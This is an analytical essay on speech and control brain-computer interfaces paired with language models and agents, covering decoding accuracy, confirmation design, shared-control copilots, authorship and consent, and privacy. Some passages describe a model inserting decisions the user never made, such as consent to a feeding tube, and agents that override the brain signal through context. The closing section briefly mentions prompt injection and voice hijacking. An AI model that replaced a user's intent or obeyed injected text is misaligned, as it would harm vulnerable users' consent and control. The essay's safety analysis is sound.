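Users may also worry that a speech BCI will reveal what they say to themselves. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues studied this in four people with implants, including Harrell (*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, 2025). In the motor cortex, imagined words produced patterns similar to those of attempted words, but weaker. Decoders trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined sentences better than chance in all three people tested.

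Decoding partly worked even when nobody had asked participants to imagine speaking. In one task, Harrell and another participant silently counted coloured shapes on a screen, and a decoder limited to the numbers from one to twenty produced numbers that tended to rise as they counted. The researchers could not decode their thoughts in general. When the two thought freely, the output was mostly gibberish, which is still a problem if a voice reads it aloud. When asked to clear their minds, the decoder produced an average of about six words for Harrell and five for the other participant.

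One solution is to train the decoder to ignore inner speech. Kunz and colleagues trained a decoder on recordings of attempted sentences labelled with their sounds and imagined sentences labelled as silence. It could learn the difference because attempted speech also produces a distinct signal of the intention to move. The trained decoder rarely responded to imagined sentences and remained about as accurate on attempted ones. The researchers tested it only on existing recordings, not in live use.

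That approach doesn't suit people who want to communicate with inner speech, which participants preferred because it took less effort. For them, the researchers tested an imagined password, "chittychittybangbang", chosen because it has a complex sequence of sounds and rarely comes up otherwise. The system hid all its output unless it detected the password at the start of a sentence.

Participant T12 imagined 40 sentences twice each, once with the password and once without. The system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials (98.75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 93% to almost 100%). This is promising for a first test, but T12 was following instructions on a screen, and half of the sentences began with the password, which the language model had been trained to predict that often. These trials can't show how often the system would unlock by mistake during hours of ordinary thought.

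Once unlocked, the system was also much less accurate, with a word error rate of 43% on a vocabulary of only 50 words. In a separate test without the password, T12's error rate with a vocabulary of the same size was 24%. The password controls only whether the system produces a sentence, so the user still has to check that the sentence is correct.

### Stricter checks when mistakes cost more

Checking every message equally strictly would waste time on small talk. The earlier example can give a rough idea of when a check is worthwhile, assuming a selection and a yes/no answer each take five seconds. Without a check, a message takes five seconds and is wrong 10% of the time. With a 95% accurate check, a message takes 11.6 seconds on average and is wrong 0.6% of the time. Over 100 messages, the user spends an extra 11 minutes to prevent about nine errors, or roughly 70 seconds per error prevented.

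Someone who wanted coffee and got tea may prefer to take a few seconds to correct the mistake afterwards, but for an email to an employer, it is well worth taking 70 seconds to check the message before sending it.

If the system asks for a second confirmation, also 95% accurate, whenever the user accepts a message, the error rate falls from 0.6% to 0.03% and the average time rises to 17.6 seconds. Because few errors were left to prevent, the second confirmation adds about 18 minutes in total for each error it prevents. That would be excessive for ordering lunch but reasonable before refusing an operation or transferring a large sum of money.

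These numbers overstate the benefit of a second confirmation because they are calculated as if its errors were independent of the first one's. A user who has misread a sentence once will probably misread it again, and someone used to pressing "yes" may do so automatically. The second question should therefore take a different form. Before telling a doctor "I want the surgery", the system could show that sentence next to "I do not want the surgery" and ask the user to choose. Sometimes swapping their positions would make a habitual response less likely to produce the wrong answer.

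The system also has to identify which messages need a stricter check. The situation is often a better guide than the decoded text, so the system could require a stricter check after a doctor asks for consent or before it sends an email. A language model could also search the decoded text for medical terms, amounts of money or negation, but a decoding error can remove those words. If the user tries to say "I don't want the surgery" and the system writes "I don't want to hurry", the output contains no medical term. The user should be able to change the rules and turn on a stricter check at any time.

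Designers also have to decide what happens if the user doesn't respond. In casual conversation, the system could speak the sentence after a few seconds unless the user objects, which saves effort when the sentence is right. For a message that the user can't take back, silence should count as a "no", because the user may be asleep or still reading, or the signal may have been lost.

Every extra check takes time and tires the user. One selection in a P300 speller like ChatBCI takes almost 25 seconds of concentration, so two confirmations would add nearly a minute to a message. A tired user is more likely to miss an error or select the wrong answer, and may choose to say less. *Towards Predictive Communication* (2025) notes that manual correction slows spellers down and describes designs that keep several candidates for each character, so the user doesn't have to start again after every mistake.

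Speed matters to Harrell too. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface* (Harrell and Card, 2026), he writes that he can now take part in conversations with his daughter, whereas keeping up was previously "out of the question". One of the three improvements he most wants is a decoder that turns brain activity into a voice without producing text first. This would make conversation more natural but leave no time to check a sentence before others heard it. He would have to correct himself afterwards, and would still need the slower text mode for anything he couldn't take back.

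## Agents that infer intentions and carry out tasks

An agent can also act for the user, for example by opening a web page, moving a robotic arm or fetching a drink. When the brain signal is weak, the agent has to infer the goal partly from context, such as what is on the screen, where the user is looking or what they usually want. Context can make a poor decoder usable, but the agent can also rely on it so heavily that the decoder's output has no effect on what the agent does.

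Suppose a robot brings a user either tea or juice each morning. The user wants tea on 60% of mornings, and an EEG decoder identifies the right drink 80% of the time. When the decoder reports juice, the probability that the user wants juice is

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32/0.44 ≈ 73%

A robot that brings the more probable drink therefore follows the brain signal, and it is right on 80% of mornings. If the user wants tea on 95% of mornings, the same calculation gives

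(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04/0.23 ≈ 17%

The robot now brings tea regardless of the decoder's output. The robot's accuracy has risen to 95%, but the user can never get juice because the EEG signal no longer affects what the robot brings.

The robot could ask the user whenever the decoded choice differs from the user's habit. The decoder would report juice on 23% of mornings, so the robot would ask about every fourth day, and 19 times out of 23 the user would want tea. Recording a few more seconds of EEG before asking would avoid many of these needless questions.

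### Inferring which post a user wants

*Human intention inference with a large language model can enhance brain-computer interface control* (Shiinoki, Iwama and Ushiba, 2025) describes an agent that inferred which posts participants intended to select in a social networking application. The agent received neural signals, eye movements and information about the screen. Unlike an ordinary decoder, which learns only from recordings, it could also draw on a language model's general knowledge of human behaviour and brain activity.

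The agent averaged 79% accuracy among the 11 of 20 participants whose neural signals the abstract calls "responsive", and it outperformed conventional decoders that learn only from data. The abstract gives no accuracy for the other nine. If they averaged 50%, for example, the average for all 20 would be 66%.

The abstract does not state how the researchers identified the responders. If they used a separate recording, 79% is a fair estimate for people with a usable signal, but it is too high if they picked the people for whom the agent worked well.

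Shiinoki and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, and concluded that context, the combination of neural and eye signals, and the model's background knowledge were all critical. This is good evidence that context helped, but it doesn't show how accurate the agent would have been with context alone, and the abstract gives no figure for this. An agent with only an eye tracker and a view of the screen might do quite well, because someone who looks at a post for a long time may well want to open it.

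The brain signal could still be valuable if it eases the Midas touch problem by helping to show whether someone wants to select the post they are looking at or is just reading it. But an agent that relies on gaze would help less in late-stage ALS.

### Sharing control of a cursor and a robotic arm

The best measurements of shared control come from *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study at the University of California, Los Angeles. Four participants wearing EEG caps did the same tasks with and without an AI "copilot". Three had no motor impairment, and the fourth was a man paralysed from the waist down.

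A neural network extracted features from the EEG while participants made or attempted movements, such as moving the left leg. A Kalman filter, which combines each noisy measurement with a prediction based on earlier ones, turned the features into a direction and speed. The copilot used this decoded movement to help infer the participant's goal. Sangjoon Lee, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* that it also used the recent history of control, the rules of the task and information about the surroundings, such as a video feed of the arm.

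The researchers took care to exclude eye movements, which also show up in EEG. During training, a prompt such as "Left Leg" could appear at any of eight places on the screen, so the participant's gaze direction gave the decoder no useful information about the prompted movement. When the researchers later tried to read the prompt's position from the network's internal state, they did not consistently beat chance. This makes the approach more promising for people with poor eye control than one that relies on gaze.

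In the cursor task, participants had to move a cursor to eight targets arranged in a circle and hold it on each for half a second. The copilot was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that with the copilot, participants without paralysis reached targets 2.1 times as fast on average, and the paralysed participant 3.9 times as fast.

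In the other task, participants moved blocks on a table with a robotic arm. They steered the arm horizontally, and the software controlled its height. A camera and an image-recognition model located the blocks and the crosses that marked where to put them. Whenever the arm came within 2.54 cm of the centre of an available block or cross, it automatically picked up or put down a block. Without the copilot, participants often failed to grasp or place blocks.

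The number of successful trials with a single block shows how much this helped:

| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Unimpaired participant H1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Unimpaired participant H2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Unimpaired participant H4 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The paralysed participant succeeded with the copilot in 10 of 32 trials. If each trial called for a particular one of the four blocks and four crosses, an arm that chose both at random would succeed in two of 32 on average, so the copilot was not simply doing the task by itself. Much of its contribution was grasping and placing blocks precisely, which users can hand over while still choosing which block to move.

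In a longer task, participants had to move four blocks in a given order. The paralysed participant could not do this without the copilot but took about six and a half minutes with it, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* gives his success rate as 93%, which would be 26 of the 28 blocks in his seven attempts.

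That is three times his success rate with a single block, even though the longer task sounds harder. He probably did better on the longer task because he could pick up a misplaced block and try again. In the single-block task, the trial ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere, or after 40 seconds of moving the arm.

### When the copilot infers the wrong goal

The UCLA researchers changed the rule for picking up and placing blocks partway through the paralysed participant's attempts at the longer task. In the first four attempts, the arm had to be close to an object, and that object had to score higher than the others on a measure that combined its distance with the direction of the decoded movement. Twice the arm reached a cross but did not release the block, causing delays of 18.4 and 10.7 seconds. Once it picked up the wrong block, causing a delay of 5.3 seconds.

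Under the simpler rule, the arm acts on any available object it reaches. This requires fewer assumptions about what the user wants, but the arm can pick up a block that the user only meant to pass over. The blocks were 12 to 14 cm apart, leaving at least 7 cm between the zones where the arm would act. On a crowded kitchen table, those zones could overlap. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* lists unknown targets and changing surroundings among the unsolved problems.

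The experiment also limited the consequences of mistakes. The arm could not leave a fixed area, and it had to wait five seconds after each action before starting another, which gave the participant time to steer away. Mistakes with wooden blocks are also easier to undo than mistakes with a cup of tea.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández points out that the study included only one patient, had no control group, and used tasks that did not simulate daily life. The lack of a control group matters less for comparing performance with and without AI, because each participant did the tasks both ways. It is much harder to say how many other people with paralysis would benefit.

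The researchers also tested two other people with paraplegia for one day but did not continue, because their EEG changed too little when they attempted leg movements. These two participants might have done better with other movements or mental tasks, but the researchers did not try any. As with the responders in Shiinoki and colleagues' study, the AI helped people who already had a usable signal. Neither result shows that an agent can make up for a missing signal, since without one it would have to choose from context alone.

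### How much the agent should decide

Researchers divided work between BCI users and machines well before they added language models. In *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control*, 18 of the papers covered (27%) explicitly discussed shared control. At the lowest level of shared control, the device only passes sensor information to the user. At higher levels, it avoids obstacles, makes emergency stops or navigates semi-autonomously.

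*Shared Control of Bimanual Robotic Limbs With a Brain-Machine Interface for Self-Feeding* describes a pair of robotic arms that help a person eat. The user can choose which food to eat and how big a piece to cut, and the robot does the rest. The researchers eventually want adjustable autonomy, in which the system makes the best use of whatever brain signals are available, including signals that get worse over time. This could keep a device useful as a disease progresses. But if the robot takes over more decisions as the signal weakens, the user loses control while also becoming less able to object.

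The editorial *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* describes work by Douglas and colleagues in which several users coordinated several robots, and greater autonomy reduced the users' workload while preserving accuracy. However, *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier research in which users preferred more control, even though highly autonomous systems can outperform direct brain control. These findings are compatible because some people will accept extra work or a few more mistakes to make the decisions themselves.

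In their position paper on Brain-Agent Collaboration, Chen and colleagues go further and argue that the agent should be an active partner that anticipates goals, plans and asks questions. In one of their scenarios, a person with a severe motor impairment wants to change something in their surroundings and forms a general goal instead of spelling out commands. The agent interprets the goal, asks for clarification and receives yes/no approvals through the brain signal. If the user is cold, for instance, the agent might offer to close the window and, after a "no", to turn up the heating.

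In the other scenario, the agent takes more initiative. A stroke survivor exercises with a robotic exoskeleton while the agent monitors brain activity for signs of fatigue or frustration and adjusts the exercise. But the patient has not asked for an easier exercise, and may be frustrated but determined to continue. The agent should therefore suggest the change and let the patient decline it.

Chen and colleagues insist that users must keep "supervisory control" with as little mental effort as possible. They also describe an AI assistant for BCI researchers with "adaptive autonomy", meaning that it adjusts how independently it acts to suit the task. In a communication aid, it would be better to let the user set the limits, because an overconfident agent that set its own could stop asking the user when it should.

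One of their proposed measures is the explicit disagreement rate:

EDR = (number of explicit disagreements / number of interactions) × 100%

They take a higher disagreement rate as a sign that users are checking the agent's output rather than just accepting it. But the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent is wrong. If an agent makes mistakes in 5% of interactions and its user objects to all of them, the disagreement rate is 5%. The rate is also 5% if the agent makes mistakes in 25% of interactions and the user objects to only a fifth of them, but that user lets 20 mistakes through in every 100 interactions.

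The opposing concern is that an agent that guesses intentions better leaves the user less to decide. Someone who can only answer yes or no can reject the agent's proposals but can't make their own, and may settle for one that is good enough, as with a speller's suggestions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge risks to autonomy and respond with continuous human oversight and ways for users to correct errors. Those safeguards help when the user dislikes a proposal, but less so when the user would have preferred something the agent never proposed.

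Still, having the agent do less would not always give the user more control. The paralysed man in the UCLA study could not move any block into place without the copilot, so for him the AI made choices possible. The concern seems most justified when the agent chooses the goal, and least justified when it takes over a task such as closing a gripper. To test this, researchers should measure success separately for unusual requests, such as how often a user who normally drinks tea gets juice when they want it.

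### Chatbots and agents used with implants

People with implants have already used chatbots, but the public evidence is all from individual uses and demonstrations. Bradford Smith's use of Grok, reported in 2025, was limited to drafting text replies. In late October 2026, Neuralink showed a Grok agent that acts on a computer.

Гоменюк (2026), in *В нейроинтерфейс Neuralink встроили чат-бот Grok*, reports that Neuralink's engineers built the prototype agent during a three-day hackathon. The user starts the agent by mentally saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. The engineers tested it successfully with one person who has the implant. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026) identifies him as Kenneth, who has had ALS for seven years, and reports that the agent took over the screen and opened YouTube.

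The same hackathon produced several communication tools. One sends the implant user's synthetic voice directly into a phone call, and Kenneth used it to call his wife. He also ordered coffee in a café through Neuralink's phone app, Bloom. Another is a keyboard that lets him enter decoded speech in any iPhone app and choose from several likely replacements when a word is wrong. These tools could matter more to him than the agent, because they let him hold conversations himself.

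Both reports describe the agent as a prototype, and 凤凰网 adds that Neuralink calls it an early exploration. Neither gives a success rate, the number of attempts or the time a task took. The demonstration shows that one person could use an implant to start an agent and have it open a website. 凤凰网's enthusiastic article also describes an agent that carries out whatever the user thinks of, but this is still a prediction.

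An agent can carry out a task from one instruction, whereas moving a cursor with an implant may take dozens of small steps. But because the user no longer has to watch each step, they have less opportunity to notice a mistake before the task is finished. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 67% of the time. Chen and colleagues also warn that a language model's errors can become more serious when it chains actions together. A good agent can correct some of its own mistakes, but not a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

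Starting the agent by accident is another risk. Kenneth previously had to press a button before and after speaking, which was a burden for someone with ALS. The engineers replaced the button with software that detects from his brain activity when he is trying to speak. This makes conversation much easier, but now only the wake phrase, "Hey Neuralink", separates instructions for the agent from everything else he says. Neither report gives a success rate for the phrase, whereas Kunz and colleagues measured one for their imagined password.

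Opening YouTube by mistake does little harm, because the user can close it. An agent with control of the whole computer might also send a message or delete a file, so it should ask for confirmation before doing anything the user can't undo. The user also needs a way to stop the agent partway through a task without relying on the speech decoder.

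## Authorship, responsibility, privacy and security

Suppose a man with ALS uses a system like EEGChat to talk to his doctor, who asks, "What would you like us to do next?" He has questions about feeding tubes, so he selects the keyword "Feeding tube". The language model writes "I'd like to have the feeding tube put in", and the synthetic voice says it. The hospital fits the tube the next day. Afterwards, the man spells out on a letter board that he had only wanted to ask about it.

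A real hospital would want more than one sentence before operating, but the mistake could still go unnoticed in a longer conversation if the doctor's later questions were only about dates and anaesthetics.

### When a sentence counts as the user's own

The man chose the subject by selecting "Feeding tube", but the model supplied the decision. That keyword also fits "I don't want a feeding tube", so selecting it was not enough to make the sentence his.

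Approval is better evidence, because he would have seen the decision before the doctor heard it. He might still misread the sentence, or the system might decode his "no" as a "yes".

Failure to object is the weakest evidence that a user approves of a sentence, because a silent user may be asleep. EEGChat gave the man no chance to object before the doctor heard the sentence.

Even a deliberate approval can be hard to interpret. *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices* points out that operating a BCI speech device is an acquired skill, and that the device's limitations affect how far users can claim its output as their own. The man might approve a sentence that is roughly right because rejecting it would take another minute, in which case his reason would have more to do with the device's speed than with the tube.

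Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, argue that a sentence belongs to the user if, after reflecting on it and knowing that the device influenced it, the user would endorse it as consistent with their values, desires and beliefs. If the sentence is out of character, the user must be able to give other reasons for endorsing it. Users can therefore own a sentence that the device largely predicted, just as people sometimes tell a friend "you took the words out of my mouth". They can also disown a perfectly decoded sentence, such as an intrusive thought that the device spoke aloud.

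Maslen and Rainey chose this test partly because speakers often have only "hazy intentions", a general aim without the words to express it. The user may therefore have no finished sentence in mind to compare with the output. The man may not have decided about the tube, in which case any sentence announcing a decision would have been inaccurate.

By their test, the sentence was not the man's, even if he approved it by accident. That seems right, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whether to operate. Nobody can observe what a patient would endorse on reflection, and someone who regrets an operation may sincerely misremember what he wanted. Maslen and Rainey accept that important decisions may require stricter proof than ownership itself does. Whether the sentence expressed the man's wishes is therefore a separate question from whether the doctor had good enough grounds to act on it, and his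 approval matters mainly to the second.

### Can an interpreter erode agency?

*Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* argues that a language model acting as interpreter can gradually replace what the user meant. It describes three stages:

1. The decoder reduces a complicated state of mind to a simple signal.
2. The language model interprets that signal using the context, the patterns in its training text and its tendency to produce a coherent answer.
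3. The model turns its interpretation into polished language.

The man was worried about choking and nervous about surgery, but the model received only "Feeding tube". It filled the gap with something a patient might say. The sentence was also more fluent than anything he could have spelled out in the same time, so the doctor had little reason to doubt it.

The argument is conceptual and includes no data on how often this happens. The benchmark on intent drift gives some support to the second stage, since models often changed the meaning of damaged text. But the first stage isn't specific to language models, because people using a letter-by-letter speller also have to compress their worries into a few words.

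*Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* argues for language models that work like autocorrect, bringing an inaccurate decoder's output closer to what the user intended. It acknowledges that models that predict text, like autocomplete, may force users to trade control for speed.

This distinction resolves much of the disagreement. When Casey Harrell tries to say a whole sentence, his brain signal contains evidence about every word, but EEGChat's signal contained no evidence about whether the man wanted the tube, so no model could have recovered his decision from it.

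Erosion may also be gradual. Van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, suggest that people may accept a sentence that is close enough to what they meant, then come to believe it because they said it. If a model always makes the man sound brave about his illness, his family may stop asking whether he is afraid, and he may find it harder to bring up. Nobody has shown this with a BAI, and finding out would take months of use.

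### The demand for a veto

Maslen and Rainey want developers to give users a "go" command, which starts speech, and a veto that can stop it partway through. They compare speech BCIs with predictive text on a phone. Predictive text also changes people's words, but the writer sees a draft and has to press "send". They did not expect continuous speech to allow a drafting stage, which makes the veto more important.

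Chandler, Van der Loos and colleagues (2022), in *Brain Computer Interfaces and Communication Disabilities*, suggest having users endorse or reject each utterance through a separate mental task. *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* goes further, recommending that users be able to edit or veto anything the model writes, see which parts came from the model, and keep a way of communicating without one. The man's letter board was such a method, but nobody used it until after the operation.

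The main objection to requiring BAI users to approve every draft is the burden on them. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues warn that it would make speech much slower and less continuous. People who can speak don't have to certify each sentence before others will listen, and the requirement would add this work for people who already communicate slowly and tire easily.

Demanding proof can also lead listeners to disbelieve users. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues want conversation partners to allow corrections, but not to keep doubting something the user has repeatedly confirmed. Chandler and colleagues cite a survey of 40 adults who used communication aids, 45% of whom had experienced crime or abuse. Abuse becomes harder to report if listeners distrust everything users communicate through the device. Chandler and colleagues also caution against treating difficulty in communicating a choice as an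 inability to make one.

It seems reasonable to require every BAI to let users veto a sentence at any time, since this burdens them much less than having to approve every sentence. Compulsory approval is justified only when a sentence could lead to something serious or irreversible, and even then the listener can help check what the user means. The doctor could have asked, "Do you want the operation, or do you want to talk about it first?" The man could have answered with one more selection, and his answer would probably have exposed the mistake.

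A yes or no may not be enough for a grave decision such as ending life-sustaining treatment. Chandler and colleagues cite the neurologist James Bernat, who argues that such a decision requires detailed and repeated communication. A language model could make that possible for someone who can make only a few selections a minute. But as the model writes more of the patient's side of the conversation, the doctor can be less certain that the reasons are the patient's own.

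### The warning from facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand, arm or shoulder of a disabled person while they point to letters. The method spread in the 1980s and 1990s because it seemed to reveal unexpected abilities in people with autism, cerebral palsy or intellectual disability. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* describes how a girl with a severe intellectual disability used it to ask to leave her institution and go to school, and how a court granted her request. In several US cases, facilitated messages contained allegations of sexual abuse.

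In facilitated communication, messages typed with a helper's support came from the helper. *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a systematic review, found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's 2018 position statement, *Facilitated Communication*, says that nobody should use the technique. It lists false allegations of abuse and delayed access to methods that work among the harms. According to the prevailing explanation, the helpers guided the typing without realising it, so their sincerity was not evidence that the words were the user's.

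#### The test that exposed it

Nicoli, Pavon and colleagues (2023), in *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text*, describe the usual test, called message passing. The user has to type information that the helper doesn't have or that the researchers have misinformed the helper about. For example, the researchers might show the user a key and the helper a cup. If the user then types "cup", the word came from the helper. Very few messages got through correctly.

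Researchers could give an AI agent the same test. They would show the user a picture that the agent cannot access, then have someone ask what it was. They could mislead the agent by adding a line to the conversation transcript. If the user saw a dog but the transcript mentions a cat, and the voice says "It was a cat", the answer probably came from the agent.

A hospital could run a short version of this test before asking for consent, with ten yes/no questions about pictures that only the patient has seen. A system that answered at random, regardless of the patient's brain signals, would get all ten right once in 1,024 attempts on average. The system should answer in full sentences so the test covers the language model as well as the decoder.

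Software also allows tests that would be impossible with a human helper. Engineers could give the model the same keyword and transcript 100 times. If it wrote 70 sentences agreeing to the feeding tube and 30 asking about it, the keyword clearly did not establish whether the user agreed. Engineers could also keep the transcript the same and substitute a different brain recording, as researchers have done with speech decoders.

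#### Where the comparison fails

Facilitated messages failed the test almost completely, but EEGChat and Harrell's system transmit information from the user. An AI agent is therefore more likely to mix its own content with the user's than to replace it entirely.

This makes a pass or fail result less informative. A system could name every picture correctly and still turn "Feeding tube" into a statement of consent, so researchers need to test the details that matter, such as whether the user agrees, refuses or is asking a question. A failed test is also ambiguous for people with aphasia, who may recognise a pictured dog but not the word for it.

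Nicoli and colleagues partly disagree with the consensus on facilitated communication. They analysed Italian texts from 17 users, found traces of the users' own style alongside the helpers', and concluded that the texts were stylistically co-authored. They acknowledge that their method cannot show whose thoughts the texts expressed.

The same limit applies to a personalised language model. If developers trained it on the man's old emails, it could generate a message in his style agreeing to the operation. His family might say "that sounds just like him", but the resemblance would show only that the model had learned his style.

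### Who might be responsible

Maslen and Rainey distinguish responsibility from ownership. Someone who knows that a device sometimes produces the wrong words may be responsible for allowing its output without deserving blame for the particular words. Chandler and colleagues similarly conclude that users could be liable for negligence if they rely on an unreliable device where harm is reasonably foreseeable, but that using an imperfect aid will often be reasonable for someone who has no alternative.

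In the feeding-tube case, the user is also the person harmed. Responsibility for the operation could fall on several people or companies:

| Party | What they controlled | What might count against them |
|---|---|---|
| User | The selection, and whether to use the system for this conversation | Relying on it for consent while knowing that it often adds decisions |
| Doctor | Whether to ask again before operating | Acting on a single unconfirmed sentence |
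| Developer | The keywords, the prompt and the approval step | Letting the voice announce a medical decision without approval |
| Model supplier | The model and the information about its limits | Concealing a known fault, or recommending the model for medical consent |

The clinicians who set up the system might share the blame if they turned off the approval step or told the hospital that the voice always spoke the patient's own words.

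Chandler and colleagues, who mainly discuss Canadian law, write that a doctor who treats a patient without valid consent may be committing a civil wrong or a crime. The law often protects a doctor who reasonably but mistakenly believed the patient had consented, though usually only if the doctor took reasonable steps to check. In 2022, Chandler and colleagues considered it unclear what those steps would be when a patient consents through speech decoded from the brain, and whether the law would accept such consent at all.

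The other parties can more easily blame each other. The developer may blame the model, and the supplier may say that the developer used it for something it was not designed to do. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues add that the BCI cannot bear blame or liability. A record of the selected keyword, the generated sentence and any approval would at least show at which stage the content of the message was decided.

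An older case suggests how courts might treat words that someone else prepared. In *Byndom v. State* (Arkansas Supreme Court, 2001), a woman with cerebral palsy and intellectual disabilities used a speech computer to testify about a sexual assault. A rehabilitation worker had asked her yes/no questions to learn which phrases to program into it. As Chandler and colleagues describe it, the trial court excluded the programmed statements as hearsay but allowed her yes/no answers. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction and held that using the device was not hearsay when she was present and could answer questions with the words she wanted.

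A court that followed this reasoning might care less about who wrote a sentence than about whether the speaker could answer questions about it. This would give the doctor another reason to ask a follow-up question.

### What current rules cover

None of the main rules on neurotechnology and AI says when a generated sentence counts as a user's consent.

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2021 guidance covers implanted BCIs for people with paralysis or amputation. It advises developers on laboratory testing and clinical trials but has no specific requirements for sentences written by a language model. It also wouldn't apply to a system like EEGChat, which reads brain activity from the scalp.

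UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, is broader but not legally binding. Under it, governments should protect mental privacy, freedom of thought and neural data. These protections concern access to the brain and influence over it, and include no test of whether a generated sentence matches what someone meant.

The EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text or audio to mark the output as artificial in a machine-detectable form. Tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the meaning of the input are exempt. A model that turns "Feeding tube" into a decision would probably not be exempt, but the doctor could not tell from a marker in the audio file which part of the sentence the model had added. As adopted in 2024, the Act also classes AI in many medical devices as high-risk,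 which brings duties such as human oversight and record-keeping.

*Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* considers all such rules inadequate. It argues that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people correct data after it is recorded, but a language model changes their meaning as they communicate. The man could have the sentence corrected in his medical record, but this would not remove the tube. The paper proposes that regulators certify language models before the models interpret neural data, and that the law recognise these interpretations as a new class of data.

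Certification could catch models that habitually add decisions. A new class of data would help the patient less, because consent law already requires the patient's agreement. Doctors lack an accepted procedure for checking that agreement when a language model has written the answer.

### Keeping secrets and telling lies

Meunier and colleagues argue that BAI users must be able to control what they share and to lie. The man might want to tell his daughter that he slept well when he didn't.

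The list of options can make this difficult. EEGChat answers requests for a name or address from its stored personal details, so a user could give a nosy caller a false name only if they had stored one in advance. Otherwise they could only decline to answer.

Some decoding methods could also make lying harder. Žák and Grosse-Wentrup's proposed auditory system would not require the user to select an answer deliberately. If the user's daughter asks how he slept, "badly" might evoke the strongest brain response because it is true, though nobody has tested this. A deliberate selection step would let him choose "well" instead.

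Sankaran and Chiong (2026), in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, approach privacy by asking whether a brain signal carries "communicative intent". Signals that control the speech muscles are strongest when someone is trying to speak. Signals that represent meaning also occur when people watch a film or think privately, so a decoder that reads them is more likely to pick up what the user wanted to keep private.

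Sankaran and Chiong still oppose a ban on decoding meaning. People with damage to the brain areas that control speech may have no other option, and those areas can also carry some inner speech. Instead, they want researchers to test whether a decoder trained on intended messages also responds to private thoughts, and prospective users to help decide how aggressively language models should complete or correct their sentences.

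A BAI can also reveal private information that the decoder never read from brain activity. If the language model has the man's medical history as context, it might mention his diagnosis when he is only trying to order a taxi. The simplest protection is to give the model only the personal information it needs for the conversation.

### Remote models, local models and security

EEGChat uses Google for transcription and the synthetic voice, and OpenAI for its language models. Between them, the two companies receive both sides of the conversation, though neither needs the EEG. In the feeding-tube case, that would include the doctor's words as well as the patient's.

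A local model, like the one in ChatBCI-Assist, avoids sending the text to a remote language model. The rest of the conversation stays private only if transcription and speech synthesis also run on the user's computer. Personalisation adds another risk, because a model trained on someone's messages may repeat private details. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues cite interviews in which potential users worried that such models might "reveal too much". Chen and colleagues suggest federated learning, in which each user's computer trains a shared model and sends back only the changes to the model, so the recordings can stay on that computer.

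Data stored at home can still reach a court. Chandler and colleagues describe an Ohio man whose house burned down. Police used a warrant to obtain his pacemaker data, and a cardiologist found his account of escaping with his belongings "highly improbable". A BAI's log could help the man with the feeding tube by showing that he selected only a topic. But if it also kept drafts he rejected, someone might later present them as things he had thought or wanted to say. Users should be able to decide what the log keeps and for how long.

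Text from a conversation partner could also manipulate the agent, a risk Meunier and colleagues call prompt injection. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues describe a more direct attack, in which a hacker takes over the output and makes the voice say things unrelated to the user's brain activity. An approval step on the same computer might not help, because the hacker could fake the approval too. Before an operation, the doctor should therefore confirm the decision without the computer, for example with the man's letter board.
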